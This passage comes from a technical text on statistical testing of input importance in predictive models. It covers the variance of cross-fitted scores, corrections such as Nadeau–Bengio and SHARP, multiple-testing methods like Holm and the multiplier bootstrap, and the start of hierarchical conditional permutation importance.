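Tabular foundation models may greatly reduce the computation LOCO requires. These are large networks, trained in advance on many tables, that take a new data set as context and predict new rows without further training. Leaving an input out then means deleting its column from the context. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, computed LOCO scores this way with two such models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, and compared them with scores from boosted trees on simulated data.

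The foundation models usually ranked the inputs better and estimated their relative importance more accurately, but they were not consistently better at picking out the active inputs. They did worse in one setting with 1,000 rows, 50 inputs, an outcome made only of products and a correlation of 0.9 within pairs. There, TabPFN-3 found about 67% of the active inputs, TabICLv2 57% and boosted trees 75% on average.

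Yasenov and Adams-Cohen gave each method the number of active inputs and had it select that many from the top of its ranking. An analyst with real data does not know this number and needs a p-value to decide how many inputs to select. A better predictor should increase power, but the difference in loss still vanishes for null inputs, so LOCO needs the same repairs with a foundation model as with a perceptron.

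## Turning cross-fitted scores into a p-value when the folds share training data

Cross-fitting produces one importance score per row. Two tests are commonly used to turn these $n$ scores into a p-value. The pooled test, which PermFIT uses, is a z-test that treats the scores as a single sample. The fold-level test is a t-test on the $K$ averages of the scores within each fold. Paillard and colleagues use it in their hierarchical version of CPI.

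When the folds are the same size, both tests use the same mean and differ only in the standard error and the cut-off. The pooled test assumes that all rows are independent, while the fold-level test assumes only that the folds are. Neither assumption is true, because rows in the same fold get their scores from the same network, and every fold is part of the training data for the networks that score the other folds.

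### What each standard error leaves out

In *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) show that three numbers describe all of this dependence. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one row's score, $\omega$ the covariance between two rows in the same fold, and $\gamma$ the covariance between two rows in different folds. With $m = n/K$ rows per fold, the variance of the mean score is

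$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\sigma^2 + (m-1)\,\omega + (n-m)\,\gamma\right].$$

The pooled test's variance estimate covers roughly the first term and omits the other two. The fold-level test's estimate also includes $\omega$, because a shared network makes the fold averages vary more. This estimate is still too small, by exactly $\gamma$ on average.

Even tiny covariances matter because there are so many pairs of rows. With 1,000 rows, ten folds and a correlation of 0.01 between any two scores, the true standard error is 3.3 times the one that either test computes. If only scores from the same fold are correlated, the pooled standard error is too small by a factor of 1.4 and the fold-level one is about right.

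$\omega$ is the variance, across training sets, of a trained model's expected score on fresh rows, and its size depends on the importance method. Under CPI with an exact conditional sampler, a null input has an expected score of zero for every network, so $\omega$ is zero. LOCO compares two separately trained networks, one of which can be better by chance, so $\omega$ is positive. The between-fold covariance $\gamma$ can differ from zero for both methods.

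### The cost of having only a few folds

A t-test over $K$ folds has $K-1$ degrees of freedom, which matters little at the 5% level but a lot after a Bonferroni correction. With 124 inputs, the correction lowers the significance level of each one-sided test to 0.000403. The cut-off is then about 3.35 for a normal statistic, 4.94 for a t-test over ten folds and 9.1 over five. With so few fold averages, the estimated standard error is sometimes far too small by chance, and only a high cut-off protects against the resulting false rejections.

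The usual remedy for dependence between folds raises the bar further. It comes from Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*. If $S^2$ is the sample variance of the fold averages, their correction replaces the estimated variance of the mean, $S^2/K$, with

$$\left(\frac1K + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)S^2.$$

With ten folds, the ratio of test rows to training rows is 1/9, and the correction multiplies the standard error by about 1.45. With five folds, the factor is 1.5.

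The table shows how this affects an active input whose true importance is five standard errors above zero. It assumes that the folds are independent, so it shows the loss from protecting against dependence that isn't there. The last column gives the number of rows of data needed for a 50% chance of detecting an input, relative to the pooled test.

| Test | Cut-off in uncorrected standard errors | Power | Relative number of rows |
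|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, normal | 3.35 | 95% | 1 |
| Ten folds, t-test | 4.94 | 56% | 2.0 |
| Ten folds, corrected | 7.18 | 15% | 4.3 |
| Five folds, t-test | 9.1 | 14% | 6.2 |
| Five folds, corrected | 13.7 | 4% | 14 |

Five folds are a poor choice for a fold-level test of this many inputs, with or without the correction.

### Where the correction comes from

Nadeau and Bengio derived their formula for repeated random splits, in which the same row can land in several test sets, not for $K$ separate folds. To calculate the correlation between splits, they assumed that a row's loss depends on the row and on the size of the training set, but not on which rows are in it. Under this assumption, the scores from two random splits are correlated only through the test rows they share, and the correlation is $n_{\text{test}}/(n_{\text{train}} + n_{\text{test}})$.

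In $K$-fold cross-validation the test sets do not overlap, so the same assumption would imply a correlation of zero and no correction. Using the formula on folds amounts to guessing that the averages have a correlation of $1/K$. The correction is too large if the true correlation is lower and too small if it is higher.

The guess worked well in their own simulations. They drew 500 samples of 300 rows from a letter-recognition data set and compared a classification tree with a nearest-neighbour rule. At a nominal 10% level, the uncorrected test on repeated splits rejected far too often, while the corrected test rejected about 10% of the time or slightly less. Using more than 15 splits added little power.

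### Why nobody can estimate the missing covariance in general

It would be better to estimate $\gamma$ from the data than to guess it. Bengio and Grandvalet prove that no estimator of the variance of $K$-fold cross-validation is unbiased under every distribution. They first show that such an estimator would have to be a weighted sum of products of pairs of scores. Let $\mu$ be the true mean score. The expected product is $\sigma^2+\mu^2$ for a score with itself, $\omega+\mu^2$ for two scores in the same fold and $\gamma+\mu^2$ for two in different folds. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the total weights on these three kinds of product. To match the true variance, the weights must satisfy

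$$a = \frac1n,\qquad b = \frac{m-1}{n},\qquad c = \frac{n-m}{n}.$$

They must also sum to zero, so that $\mu^2$ drops out. But these three values sum to one, so no such estimator exists.

If shared training data raise all ten fold averages by the same amount, the result looks exactly like a larger true importance. One data set gives only one draw of that common shift, and repeating the cross-validation with new folds does not give another, because the rows are the same.

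For some null inputs, the expected score is zero. Knowing this removes the constraint on the weights but does not give a useful test. The squared mean score is then an unbiased estimate of the variance of the mean score, but dividing the mean score by the square root of that estimate always gives 1 or −1.

Bengio and Grandvalet also measured the covariances in ten-fold cross-validation of linear regression with 30 inputs. With clean data, $\gamma$ contributed a lot to the variance in small samples and little in large ones. When 5% of the rows were outliers, it contributed about as much as $\sigma^2$ even with 20 rows per coefficient. Their scores were prediction errors, so the exact shares of the variance may differ for importance scores.

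### When the pooled test is justified

The theorem rules out an estimator that works for all distributions, but a good one can exist when the trained model barely depends on any single row. In *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020) prove that in that case the cross-validated mean has a normal limit and the analyst can estimate its variance consistently. Their result covers differences in loss between two models, such as LOCO scores.

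The condition limits how much a test row's loss can change when one training row changes. After subtracting the model's average loss, the mean squared change must shrink faster than $\sigma_n^2/n$, where $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance across test rows of the loss averaged over training sets. If the number of folds stays fixed, the weaker condition that the part of the loss that varies with the training set becomes negligible relative to $\sigma_n$ is enough. Bayle and colleagues list nearest neighbours, decision trees, ensembles and stochastic gradient descent among the methods that are stable enough.

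The limit is centred on the average error of the $K$ trained models. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) distinguishes this target from the average error over all training sets of the same size. The distinction matters for LOCO because chance in training can make the full network predict fresh rows better than the network trained without input $j$. A pooled test can correctly detect that difference and still lead to a false conclusion about $H_j$.

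The stability condition is often plausible for active inputs, because $\sigma_n^2$ stays positive, but it is hard to satisfy for null inputs, whose variance vanishes as described in the previous section. In CPI with a linear regression and an exact sampler, for example, changing one of $n$ training rows alters the null input's fitted weight by an amount of order $1/n$, so the mean squared change in its score is of order $1/n^2$. Since $\sigma_n^2$ is also of order $1/n^2$, the condition requires this mean squared change to be smaller than $1/n^3$. The theorem therefore covers the active inputs, which determine power, but not the null inputs, which determine the error rate.

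### False positives in 420 scenarios

*Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, a May 2026 preprint by Zeng, Li and colleagues, measures how badly the usual tests can fail. It also reviews 210 biomedical studies that tested differences in cross-validated accuracy, and finds that 97% used a test that assumes independence.

Their simulations used four data sets, from image recognition, neuroimaging, ecology and systems biology. For each run they drew a sample, made two copies and scrambled the same share of labels independently in each copy. They then trained the same algorithm on both. The two models have the same expected accuracy, so a valid test at the 5% level should find a difference at most 5% of the time. Varying the data set, the sample size, the share of scrambled labels and the tuning method gave 420 scenarios. The table shows average false-positive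 rates.

| Test | Scenarios | Ten folds, once | Ten folds, repeated 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-test on fold averages | All 420 | 19% | 77% |
| t-test on fold averages | 120 on metabolic pathways | 24% | 81% |
| t-test on single rows | 120 on metabolic pathways | 38% | 84% |

Analysts who repeat cross-fitting for stability should not run an ordinary t-test on all the resulting scores, because the test treats each new split as new data. The problem gets worse with more repetitions, until any accidental difference in the sample becomes significant and the false-positive rate approaches 100%.

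The row-level figure of 38% probably overstates the pooled test's problem for CPI. In these simulations the two models learned from different label errors, so their accuracy on fresh data differs and $\omega$ is positive. This resembles LOCO, which also compares two trained networks, whereas CPI compares a network with itself.

The Nadeau–Bengio correction reduced false positives but did not reliably control them. With repeated cross-validation, the false positive rate was significantly above 5% in 19% of scenarios with five folds and in 44% with ten. In simulations with a different design, the corrected test held its level. Its validity seems to depend on whether the guessed correlation suits the problem.

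### Splitting the data in half

Zeng and colleagues propose to estimate the correlation with a repeated split-half test, which they call SHARP. The analyst

1. divides the rows at random into two halves;
2. runs $K$-fold cross-validation separately within each half and averages the results, which gives one number per half;
3. repeats this many times with new halves;
4. uses the differences between paired halves to estimate the variance of one number, and the whole collection to estimate the correlation across repetitions;
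5. computes the standard error of the overall average from these two estimates.

Two halves from the same repetition share no rows, so their numbers are independent and the full variance can be estimated from their difference, which is not possible with ordinary folds. This does not contradict Bengio and Grandvalet's theorem, because the test no longer cross-validates on the full data set and its networks train on less than half of the rows. Nadeau and Bengio had already used the same approach in their "conservative Z" test, which takes the variance from half-sized data sets as a deliberately high estimate of the variance for the full data set.

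SHARP's false-positive rate was significantly above 5% in almost none of the 420 scenarios. Its power was 27.8 percentage points higher than that of an older valid test based on five repetitions of two-fold cross-validation, and it matched or slightly exceeded the power of the Nadeau–Bengio test. Zeng and colleagues recommend SHARP as the default, with the Nadeau–Bengio test as an alternative for small samples.

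This evidence is weaker for importance testing than for comparing algorithms. Each scenario has at most about 100 repetitions, so a false-positive rate of 8% would usually go unnoticed. All the tests used a significance level of 0.05, far above the 0.0004 that 124 inputs require. Halving the data also hurts when the network has to learn an interaction from a few hundred rows. The version with five folds and 60 repetitions trains 600 networks. That may be acceptable for CPI, which uses the same network to test every input, but LOCO on 124 inputs would need 75,000.

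### A null distribution that is not normal

All the corrections so far adjust the variance and keep a normal or t reference distribution. He and Yan (2026), in *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests*, show that this approach can fail no matter how accurate the variance is. Their test is for randomised experiments, not input importance. A model ranks people by how much a treatment should help them, and the test compares the estimated treatment effect in the upper half of the ranking with that in the lower half.

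Suppose the treatment effect does not vary with the covariates, and the model is a linear regression on a single one. The model then ranks people in either increasing or decreasing order of that covariate, and noise determines which. The noise in each fold therefore affects both that fold's own estimate and the direction of the ranking in the other folds.

The test statistic's distribution has two peaks with two folds and a long left tail with many folds. He and Yan simulated this case with 6,000 people and a two-sided 5% test.

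| Folds | Usual standard error | Nadeau–Bengio | Exact standard deviation | Joint calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.1% | 4.4% | 3.9% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 11.2% | 3.7% | 3.3% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 15.2% | 5.3% | 3.8% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 18.7% | 9.3% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| 50 | 19.3% | 12.1% | 7.7% | 4.8% |

Even the exact standard deviation, which no analyst would know, gives error rates from 3.3% to 7.7%. To correct this, He and Yan propose joint calibration. It simulates the averages used to choose the ranking together with those used to evaluate it, applies the same selection step to them, and uses the resulting statistics as the reference distribution. In their example with ten folds, its power is about 26%, compared with 10% for the Nadeau–Bengio test.

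With many covariates the distribution becomes nearly normal, but its variance stays too large. In their model the usual standard error is then about 0.78 times the true one, and adding folds does not help.

### Does this happen to importance scores?

He and Yan state their theorem for any cross-fitted statistic that meets certain conditions, and importance scores meet only some of them.

The evaluation must have mean zero under the null hypothesis, whatever model the other folds produce. CPI with an exact sampler meets this condition. Plain shuffling fails it when inputs are correlated, and LOCO fails it because the full and reduced networks can differ in accuracy.

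The training folds must also influence the model only through a fixed number of averages. A linear regression on a few inputs comes close to this, but a perceptron with 12,601 weights does not. Finally, the choice made using the training folds must depend only on the direction of the signal, not on its strength. This condition is natural for a ranking, but not for an importance score, which grows with the weight that the model gives the input.

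So the theorem does not apply directly to a perceptron's importance scores, but the mechanism behind it still might. Linear regression allows a check. Take CPI with an exact sampler, many redraws and far more rows than inputs. For a null input, the average score in fold $k$ is close to $2\hat w_k$ times the fold's average of $\varepsilon r$, where $\hat w_k$ is the fitted weight, $\varepsilon$ the noise in the outcome and $r$ the part of the input that the others cannot predict. The weight $\hat w_k$ is itself proportional to the sum of $\varepsilon r$ over the other folds. Let $Z_k$ be the standardised sum for fold $k$ and $S_k$ the total of the other folds' $Z$ values. The pooled statistic is then approximately

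$$z = \frac{\sum_k S_k Z_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k S_k^2}}.$$

The noise is used twice here, since every $Z_k$ also appears in the other folds' $S$ values. With two folds, $z$ is still exactly standard normal. With ten folds it has a long left tail, which does not cause rejections in a one-sided importance test. For a null input, the pooled test rejects about 3.7% of the time at the 5% level and about 0.031% of the time at the Bonferroni level of 0.0403%.

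The fold-level t-test does worse in the same setting. By a rough calculation for ten folds, it rejects about 0.12% of null inputs at the Bonferroni level, three times the intended rate, though its error rate at the 5% level is only slightly too high. The Nadeau–Bengio correction lowers the 0.12% to about 0.01%. For CPI with a good sampler, the pooled test looks better, with a safe error rate and much more power. This is an ideal case, though, and a network with an estimated sampler may behave differently. Joint calibration cannot settle the question, because it does not yet cover models as flexible as random forests.

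### What current software recommends

The *xplainfi* package of Burk and colleagues offers both kinds of test. For permutation importance, they recommend the Nadeau–Bengio correction with about 15 random splits. They also mention advice to use 25 splits with 90% of the rows for training. More splits lower the t cut-off for 124 inputs, to about 3.8 with 25 splits, and the correction stops the standard error from shrinking towards zero. They describe the corrected intervals as still imperfect, and using the correction with other importance methods as experimental. The package can also compute uncorrected intervals for comparison, but Burk and colleagues warn that these are not valid for inference.

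The package provides Watson and Wright's row-level test for conditional importance. They proposed it for a fixed model and a separate test set, but the package also allows it with cross-validation. LOCO also has a row-level test.

Two of the package's examples show errors that handling shared folds better would not remove. The outcome is $2x_1 + x_3$ plus noise, $x_2$ is a null input with a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$, and $x_4$ is unrelated to everything. Permutation importance with boosted trees and the Nadeau–Bengio correction gives $x_2$ a p-value of 0.004. The correction widens the standard error but does not remove the bias from shuffling.

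The other example applies LOCO's row-level test to a random forest on a single held-out set, so no folds share training data. Even after a Bonferroni correction, the p-value is about $2\times10^{-8}$ for $x_2$ and $2\times10^{-33}$ for $x_4$. The likely cause is the default number of inputs tried at each split, which is two when the forest has four inputs but only one when it has three. Deleting any column, even pure noise, therefore makes the forest worse.

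## Correcting for many inputs: Bonferroni, Holm and the distribution of the largest statistic

Once every input has a p-value, the analyst must decide which inputs to declare important. Suppose a network has eight inputs, a valid test gives the p-values below, and the FWER must not exceed 5%.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Bonferroni | Holm threshold | Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
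| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.00625 | Reject | 0.05/8 = 0.00625 | Reject |
| 2 | 0.0031 | 0.00625 | Reject | 0.05/7 = 0.00714 | Reject |
| 3 | 0.0068 | 0.00625 | Keep | 0.05/6 = 0.00833 | Reject |
| 4 | 0.0081 | 0.00625 | Keep | 0.05/5 = 0.01 | Reject |
| 5 | 0.0140 | 0.00625 | Keep | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | Stop |
| 6 | 0.0300 | 0.00625 | Keep | – | Keep |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.00625 | Keep | – | Keep |
| 8 | 0.64 | 0.00625 | Keep | – | Keep |

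Bonferroni compares every p-value with 0.05/8 and declares two inputs important. Sture Holm's 1979 rule starts with the smallest p-value and compares the $k$-th smallest of the $p$ p-values with $\alpha/(p-k+1)$. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold and does not reject that null hypothesis or any later one. Here it declares four inputs important.

Holm never rejects fewer hypotheses than Bonferroni, because its first threshold is the Bonferroni threshold and the later ones are larger. It controls the family-wise error rate under the same assumptions. Let $m$ be the number of null inputs, and consider the first null input that Holm rejects. Only active inputs were rejected before it, at most $p-m$ of them, so the current threshold is at most $\alpha/m$. A false claim therefore requires at least one of the $m$ null p-values to be at or below $\alpha/m$, and by the union bound the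 chance of that is at most $\alpha$.

There is no good reason to prefer Bonferroni to Holm for a list of p-values, but the gain from Holm is often small. With 124 inputs, the cut-off for a normal statistic starts at 3.35 standard errors. It falls by only about 0.01 after five rejections, and to 3.16 after 60, so Holm helps mostly when many inputs are active and easy to detect.

### Using the largest statistic

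Bonferroni and Holm have to allow for the worst case, in which no two null inputs ever produce a false claim in the same data set. If the test statistics tend to be large together, false claims come in clusters and a lower cut-off is enough. The ideal cut-off $c$ for $p$ null inputs with statistics $Z_1, \dots, Z_p$ satisfies

$$\Pr\left(\max_j Z_j > c\right) = \alpha.$$

Finding it requires the joint distribution of the statistics, or at least their covariance matrix if they are jointly normal.

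In 1993, Peter Westfall and Stanley Young proposed estimating this distribution by resampling. A common version repeatedly shuffles the outcome, which makes every input null, and recomputes all the statistics each time. For strong control, the null inputs' statistics must have the same joint distribution whether or not other inputs are active. Importance scores are unlikely to meet this condition, because a network trained on a shuffled outcome has nothing to learn and makes different errors. Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf later developed bootstrap step-down methods that do not need this condition.

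The Gaussian multiplier bootstrap takes much less computation because it reuses the scores of the trained networks. *Gaussian approximations and multiplier bootstrap for maxima of sums* (2012) gives its theory for large numbers of statistics. Applied to importance scores $d_{ij}$ for row $i$ and input $j$, it works as follows. The analyst

1. subtracts from each score the mean $\bar d_j$ of its input and divides by the standard deviation $s_j$;
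2. draws one standard normal number $\xi_i$ for each row and uses it for all inputs;
3. computes $Z_j^* = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_i \xi_i (d_{ij} - \bar d_j)/s_j$ for every input and records the largest;
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 many times and takes the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the cut-off;
5. rejects every input whose $z$ exceeds the cut-off, drops these inputs from the maximum and finds a new cut-off, until nothing more is rejected.

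Sharing $\xi_i$ across inputs gives the $Z_j^*$ the same correlations as the scores. *Debiased and Simultaneous Inference for Heterogeneous Factorial Effect Modifiers* (2026) uses a step-down procedure of this kind on cross-fitted scores from experiments with several treatments. It uses the same draws at every step, so the later steps add almost no computation.

The bootstrap needs many independent rows. *Beyond Gaussian Approximation* (2017) reduces the theoretical requirement from $n$ much larger than $(\log p)^7$ to $n$ much larger than $(\log p)^5$. For 124 inputs, these powers are about 60,000 and 2,600, but the theory leaves out constants, so neither is a practical minimum number of rows. Fold averages are a poor substitute for rows. *The V-fold jackknife for semiparametric inference* (2026) warns that a multiplier bootstrap on only 10 or 20 fold-level vectors may be unreliable when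 there are many parameters. Bootstrapping rows avoids this problem but ignores the dependence from shared training data described in the previous section.

The vanishing variance of null inputs' scores is a harder problem. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that returns cross-fitted LOCO scores and an estimate of their covariance matrix. The algorithm is meant for building confidence intervals for the top-ranked inputs, but such a matrix could also supply the distribution of the largest statistic. The paper's proof requires the covariance matrix to be positive definite, which rules out null inputs. All ten inputs in its simulation are active, so the simulation does not test null inputs either. The simulation also uses independent inputs and a diagonal covariance matrix, so it does not show how well the algorithm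 estimates correlations between scores.

Work on brain connectivity handles the problem by excluding some components. The theory in *Causal Inference for Preprocessed Outcomes with an Application to Functional Connectivity* (2026) leaves out components whose variance vanishes. *Causal Inference for Unobservable Multivariate Outcomes, with Applications to Brain Effective Connectivity* (2026) takes the maximum only over components whose estimated variance is above a fixed floor. For importance scores, a floor high enough to remove the null inputs could also remove weak active ones, because their scores also vary little.

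Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, mentions both Bonferroni and the multiplier bootstrap for a score that averages an input's contribution over all subsets of the other inputs. The normal limit also fails for this score when the importance is zero, although the test held its 5% level in a simulation with 500 rows and five independent inputs. The random draws used to compute the score probably add enough noise to keep the variance positive. But as with minipatch ensembles, a null input that is correlated with an active one can have positive importance, so rejecting zero importance is not the same as rejecting $H_j$ with either correction.

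### Do correlated inputs make Bonferroni wasteful?

How conservative Bonferroni is depends on the correlation between the test statistics, which can be much weaker than the correlation between the inputs. Bonferroni is therefore not necessarily very conservative when inputs are highly correlated.

A conditional test uses only $r_j$, the part of input $j$ that all the other inputs leave unexplained. Let $\Omega$ be the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix. For normal inputs with mean zero, $r_j = (\Omega X)_j/\Omega_{jj}$, and therefore

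$$\mathrm{corr}(r_j, r_k) = \frac{\Omega_{jk}}{\sqrt{\Omega_{jj}\Omega_{kk}}}.$$

This is minus the partial correlation of the two inputs, meaning their correlation once all the other inputs are held fixed.

In an autoregressive block, an input is independent of all the others once its two neighbours are known. Chakraborty, Zhang and Katsevich (2024), in *Doubly robust and computationally efficient high-dimensional variable selection*, use this fact to shorten the regressions in their simulations. When each input is regressed on all the others, the residuals of neighbours in the interior of the block have correlation $-\rho/(1+\rho^2)$, or about −0.5 at $\rho = 0.9$, and those of inputs further apart have correlation zero. In a block of ten inputs with equal correlations of 0.8, every pair of residuals has a correlation of about −0.11.

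With an accurate network, an exact sampler and many redraws, the CPI score of a null input in one row is close to $2\hat w_j\varepsilon r_j$, where $\hat w_j$ is the network's weight on the input and $\varepsilon$ is the noise in the outcome. The test statistics of two null inputs then have the same correlation as $r_j$ and $r_k$, with the sign reversed if their weights have opposite signs. For neighbours in the autoregressive block, this correlation is 0.5 or −0.5, and it is half as large with a single independent redraw per input.

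The table shows how much a perfect maximum-statistic correction could gain over Bonferroni for 124 null inputs. The autoregressive rows use the block sizes from Paillard and colleagues' simulations. Power is for a single active input whose true importance is three standard errors.

| Dependence between the test statistics | Cut-off for a 5% FWER | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown (Bonferroni) | 3.35 | 36% |
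| Independent | 3.34 | 37% |
| 0.5 between neighbours, otherwise zero | 3.33 | 37% |
| Autoregressive at 0.9 | About 3.2 | About 43% |
| 0.8 between all pairs | About 2.7 | 63% |
| All statistics identical | 1.64 | 91% |

For a conditional test on autoregressive inputs, Bonferroni loses almost nothing. The loss is modest even in the fourth row, which would apply to tests of each input on its own. Large gains over Bonferroni require a component that nearly all the statistics share.

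This calculation covers only normal inputs, accurate networks and exact samplers. A poor sampler leaves shared information in the residuals, which can make the statistics more dependent. Near-duplicates are an exception even in the ideal case, because the unexplained parts of an isolated pair with correlation $\rho$ have correlation $-\rho$. But if the 124 inputs were 62 pairs of near-duplicates, the cut-off would still be at least about 3.15, the Bonferroni value for 62 tests.

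How conservative Bonferroni is can depend more on how the test is constructed than on the inputs. Wen, Ren and Zou (2026), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures*, study scores that compare the model's error on one half of the rows, after disturbing an input, with its original error on the other half. When all inputs share the same split, the scores of null inputs are almost identical in large samples, because each is mostly the difference in noise between the two halves. The same applies to LOCO on separate halves. Bonferroni's true FWER is then close to 0.04% instead of the 5% target.

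A maximum-statistic correction could lower the cut-off to almost 1.64 in that case, but when it failed, nearly all the null inputs would pass the cut-off at once. Wen and colleagues instead draw a new split for every input, which makes the null scores nearly uncorrelated and Bonferroni close to exact again.

### How many resamplings a small threshold needs

Some tests compute a p-value by resampling an input $B$ times and counting how often the resampled statistic is at least as extreme as the observed one. If this happens $b$ times, the p-value is

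$$\frac{b+1}{B+1}.$$

In *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, Phipson and Smyth (2010) explain why the formula adds one to both the numerator and the denominator. Under the null hypothesis, the observed statistic is equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$ values, so the chance that it ranks first is $1/(B+1)$, not zero. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact under stated conditions and shows that adding the original data to the list of permutations gives the same result.

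With $B$ resamplings per input, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$. For 124 inputs and a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/124, a rejection requires $B+1 \ge 2{,}480$, or at least 2,479 resamplings per input. With only 1,000 resamplings, the test cannot reject the null hypothesis for any input.

Using $b/B$ allows a p-value of zero, which passes every threshold, but each null input has a 1 in 1,001 chance of getting one. With 119 null inputs and independent tests, the FWER is about 11%, and no correction of the p-values can lower it. Phipson and Smyth give an example with 30,000 genes and 1,000 permutations, where about 30 p-values are exactly zero even if no gene has any effect.

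The minimum number of resamplings is also too small for good power, since a single resampled statistic above the observed one prevents rejection. If an input's exact p-value is 0.0001, its null hypothesis is rejected 78% of the time with 2,479 resamplings and 99% of the time with 12,399, which allows up to four resampled statistics above the observed one. Chakraborty and colleagues use about five times $p/0.05$ resamplings per input for the holdout randomization test, where $p$ is the number of inputs. For 124 inputs, this means running the network on the scoring rows about 1.5 million times.

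The multiplier bootstrap avoids this problem because it estimates the 5% point of one maximum instead of the 0.04% point of each statistic. With 1,000 draws shared by all inputs, random error in the cut-off changes the FWER by only about 0.7 percentage points. However, the bootstrap relies on a normal approximation, while resampling the input does not.

### Accuracy far into the tail

A p-value from the normal distribution has no lower limit, but it may be badly wrong when it is small. Fan, Hall and Yao, in *To how many simultaneous hypothesis tests*, point out that the error of each p-value must be small compared with $\alpha/p$, not just small. For a mean of $n$ independent scores with skewness $\kappa$, they use the approximation

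$$\frac{\Pr(T > x)}{1-\Phi(x)} \approx \exp\left(-\frac{\kappa x^3}{3\sqrt n}\right),$$

where $T$ is the mean divided by its estimated standard error and $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The cut-off $x$ enters as a cube, so the relative error grows quickly in the tail.

With 400 scoring rows and a skewness of −1, the type-I error rate at the nominal 5% level is about 5.4%, a difference too small to detect in most simulations. At the Bonferroni level of 0.0403%, the error rate is about 0.075%, nearly double the nominal level. If all 124 inputs are null and have this skewness, the FWER is about 9%. With 10,000 rows, it falls to about 5.5%.

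Averaging CPI over many redraws can easily produce such a skewness. The score is then roughly $2\hat w_j\varepsilon r_j$, and its skewness is the product of the skewnesses of $\varepsilon$ and $r_j$, multiplied by the sign of $\hat w_j$. If both have skewness 1 and the network's weight $\hat w_j$ is negative, the score has skewness −1. A single redraw from an exact sampler makes the score of a null input symmetric, so this error disappears. This is a reason to prefer one redraw, in addition to those Reyero Lobo and colleagues give.

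Fan and colleagues prove that normal and t approximations remain accurate if $\log p$ grows more slowly than $n^{1/3}$, and that bootstrapping each statistic raises this limit to almost $n^{1/2}$. They ran simulations with 600 to 6,000 tests. The bootstrap performed better than the t distribution when each test had 20 or 50 observations. With six observations, the t distribution performed best, but all the methods were poor.

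They also give an example that applies directly to tests on fold averages. A t statistic of 6.7 from six observations has a two-sided p-value of 0.11% under the t distribution with five degrees of freedom and about $2\times10^{-11}$ under the normal distribution. With 124 inputs, only the p-value from the normal distribution is significant after the Bonferroni correction.

A benchmark that reports good calibration at 5% therefore does not establish FWER control. Measuring a rate of 0.0403% to within a tenth of its value (one standard error) requires about 248,000 independent null tests, or 2,085 repetitions with 119 null inputs each. A hundred repetitions would produce only about five false rejections. Counting the repetitions with at least one false rejection is better, because it measures the FWER directly and accounts for any dependence between the tests.

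### When to control the false discovery rate instead

On the list of eight p-values, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5% selects six inputs as important, compared with four for Holm. The sixth-smallest p-value, 0.0300, is the largest one below its threshold of 6 × 0.05/8 = 0.0375.

Controlling the false discovery rate gives a weaker guarantee than controlling the FWER. It limits the share of false claims on average over many analyses, but the share in a particular list can be higher. This suits a laboratory that will retest every selected protein, because a false lead wastes one experiment, while a missed protein may never be tested again. Controlling the FWER suits a hospital that will act on each claim without further tests. It also suits analysts who will report only part of their list, since removing claims cannot create a false one. With false discovery rate control, reporting only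 the most interesting claims can leave a much larger share of false ones.

The usual proof for Benjamini–Hochberg assumes independent tests or a particular form of positive dependence, and the opposite signs in conditional tests may violate both assumptions. Benjamini and Yekutieli's version allows any dependence but divides the thresholds by $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1p$, which is 5.4 for 124 inputs. On the list above, it rejects four hypotheses, the same number as Holm.

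Wen and colleagues control the false discovery rate without p-values. They score each input by replacing it with a constant in the trained network. The scores of null inputs should be symmetric around zero, so the number of scores below $-t$ estimates the number of false claims above $t$. For standardised inputs they recommend a constant of about 1.645. In the hospital example, replacing the null reading $x_2$ with this constant raises the error by about 0.59, compared with 0.32 under plain shuffling. Their guarantee requires the network to approach the true function quickly enough, so it does not cover a network that still relies on a null input.

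*Flexible variable selection in the presence of missing data* (2022) applies Holm to importance p-values and then adds further inputs under a less strict error rate, because the FWER may be too strict in some settings. One such rate is the probability that more than a chosen share of the claims in a single analysis are false. On the list above, Holm's four claims are all correct with probability at least 95%. When they are, adding the fifth input gives at most one false claim among five, so the probability that more than 20% of the claims are false is at most 5%.

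## Hierarchical CPI: family-wise error and ranking accuracy on correlated inputs

Conditional tests have little power for inputs that nearly duplicate each other, because each one adds little once the others are known. In the hospital example, the accurate reading $x_1$ is active, but replacing it alone with a new draw given $x_2$ raises the network's mean squared error by only about 0.012. Replacing both readings with those of another patient raises it by 2.0. A test of the pair therefore needs far fewer patients than a test of $x_1$ alone, but it shows only that at least one of the two readings is informative.

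Chamma, Thirion and Engemann built a group version of CPI in *Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping* (2024). They report that grouping the inputs, by clustering or from prior knowledge, recovers some power, and that the method controls the type-I error rate even when the groups are highly correlated. But the analyst must choose the groups in advance, and large groups are easy to detect but give little information about which input matters. To avoid this choice, Paillard and colleagues proposed hierarchical CPI, which tests groups of many sizes along a tree.

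### The procedure on a tree

For $p$ inputs, the analyst

1. clusters the inputs into a binary tree with Ward's method, which starts with every input on its own and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the variance within groups;
2. splits the rows into $K$ folds and trains one network for each fold on the other folds;
3. fits, for every group $G$ in the tree, a model that predicts the inputs in $G$ from those outside it, and draws new values for the whole group;
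4. computes the rise in the network's loss on the fold set aside, which gives $K$ scores per group;
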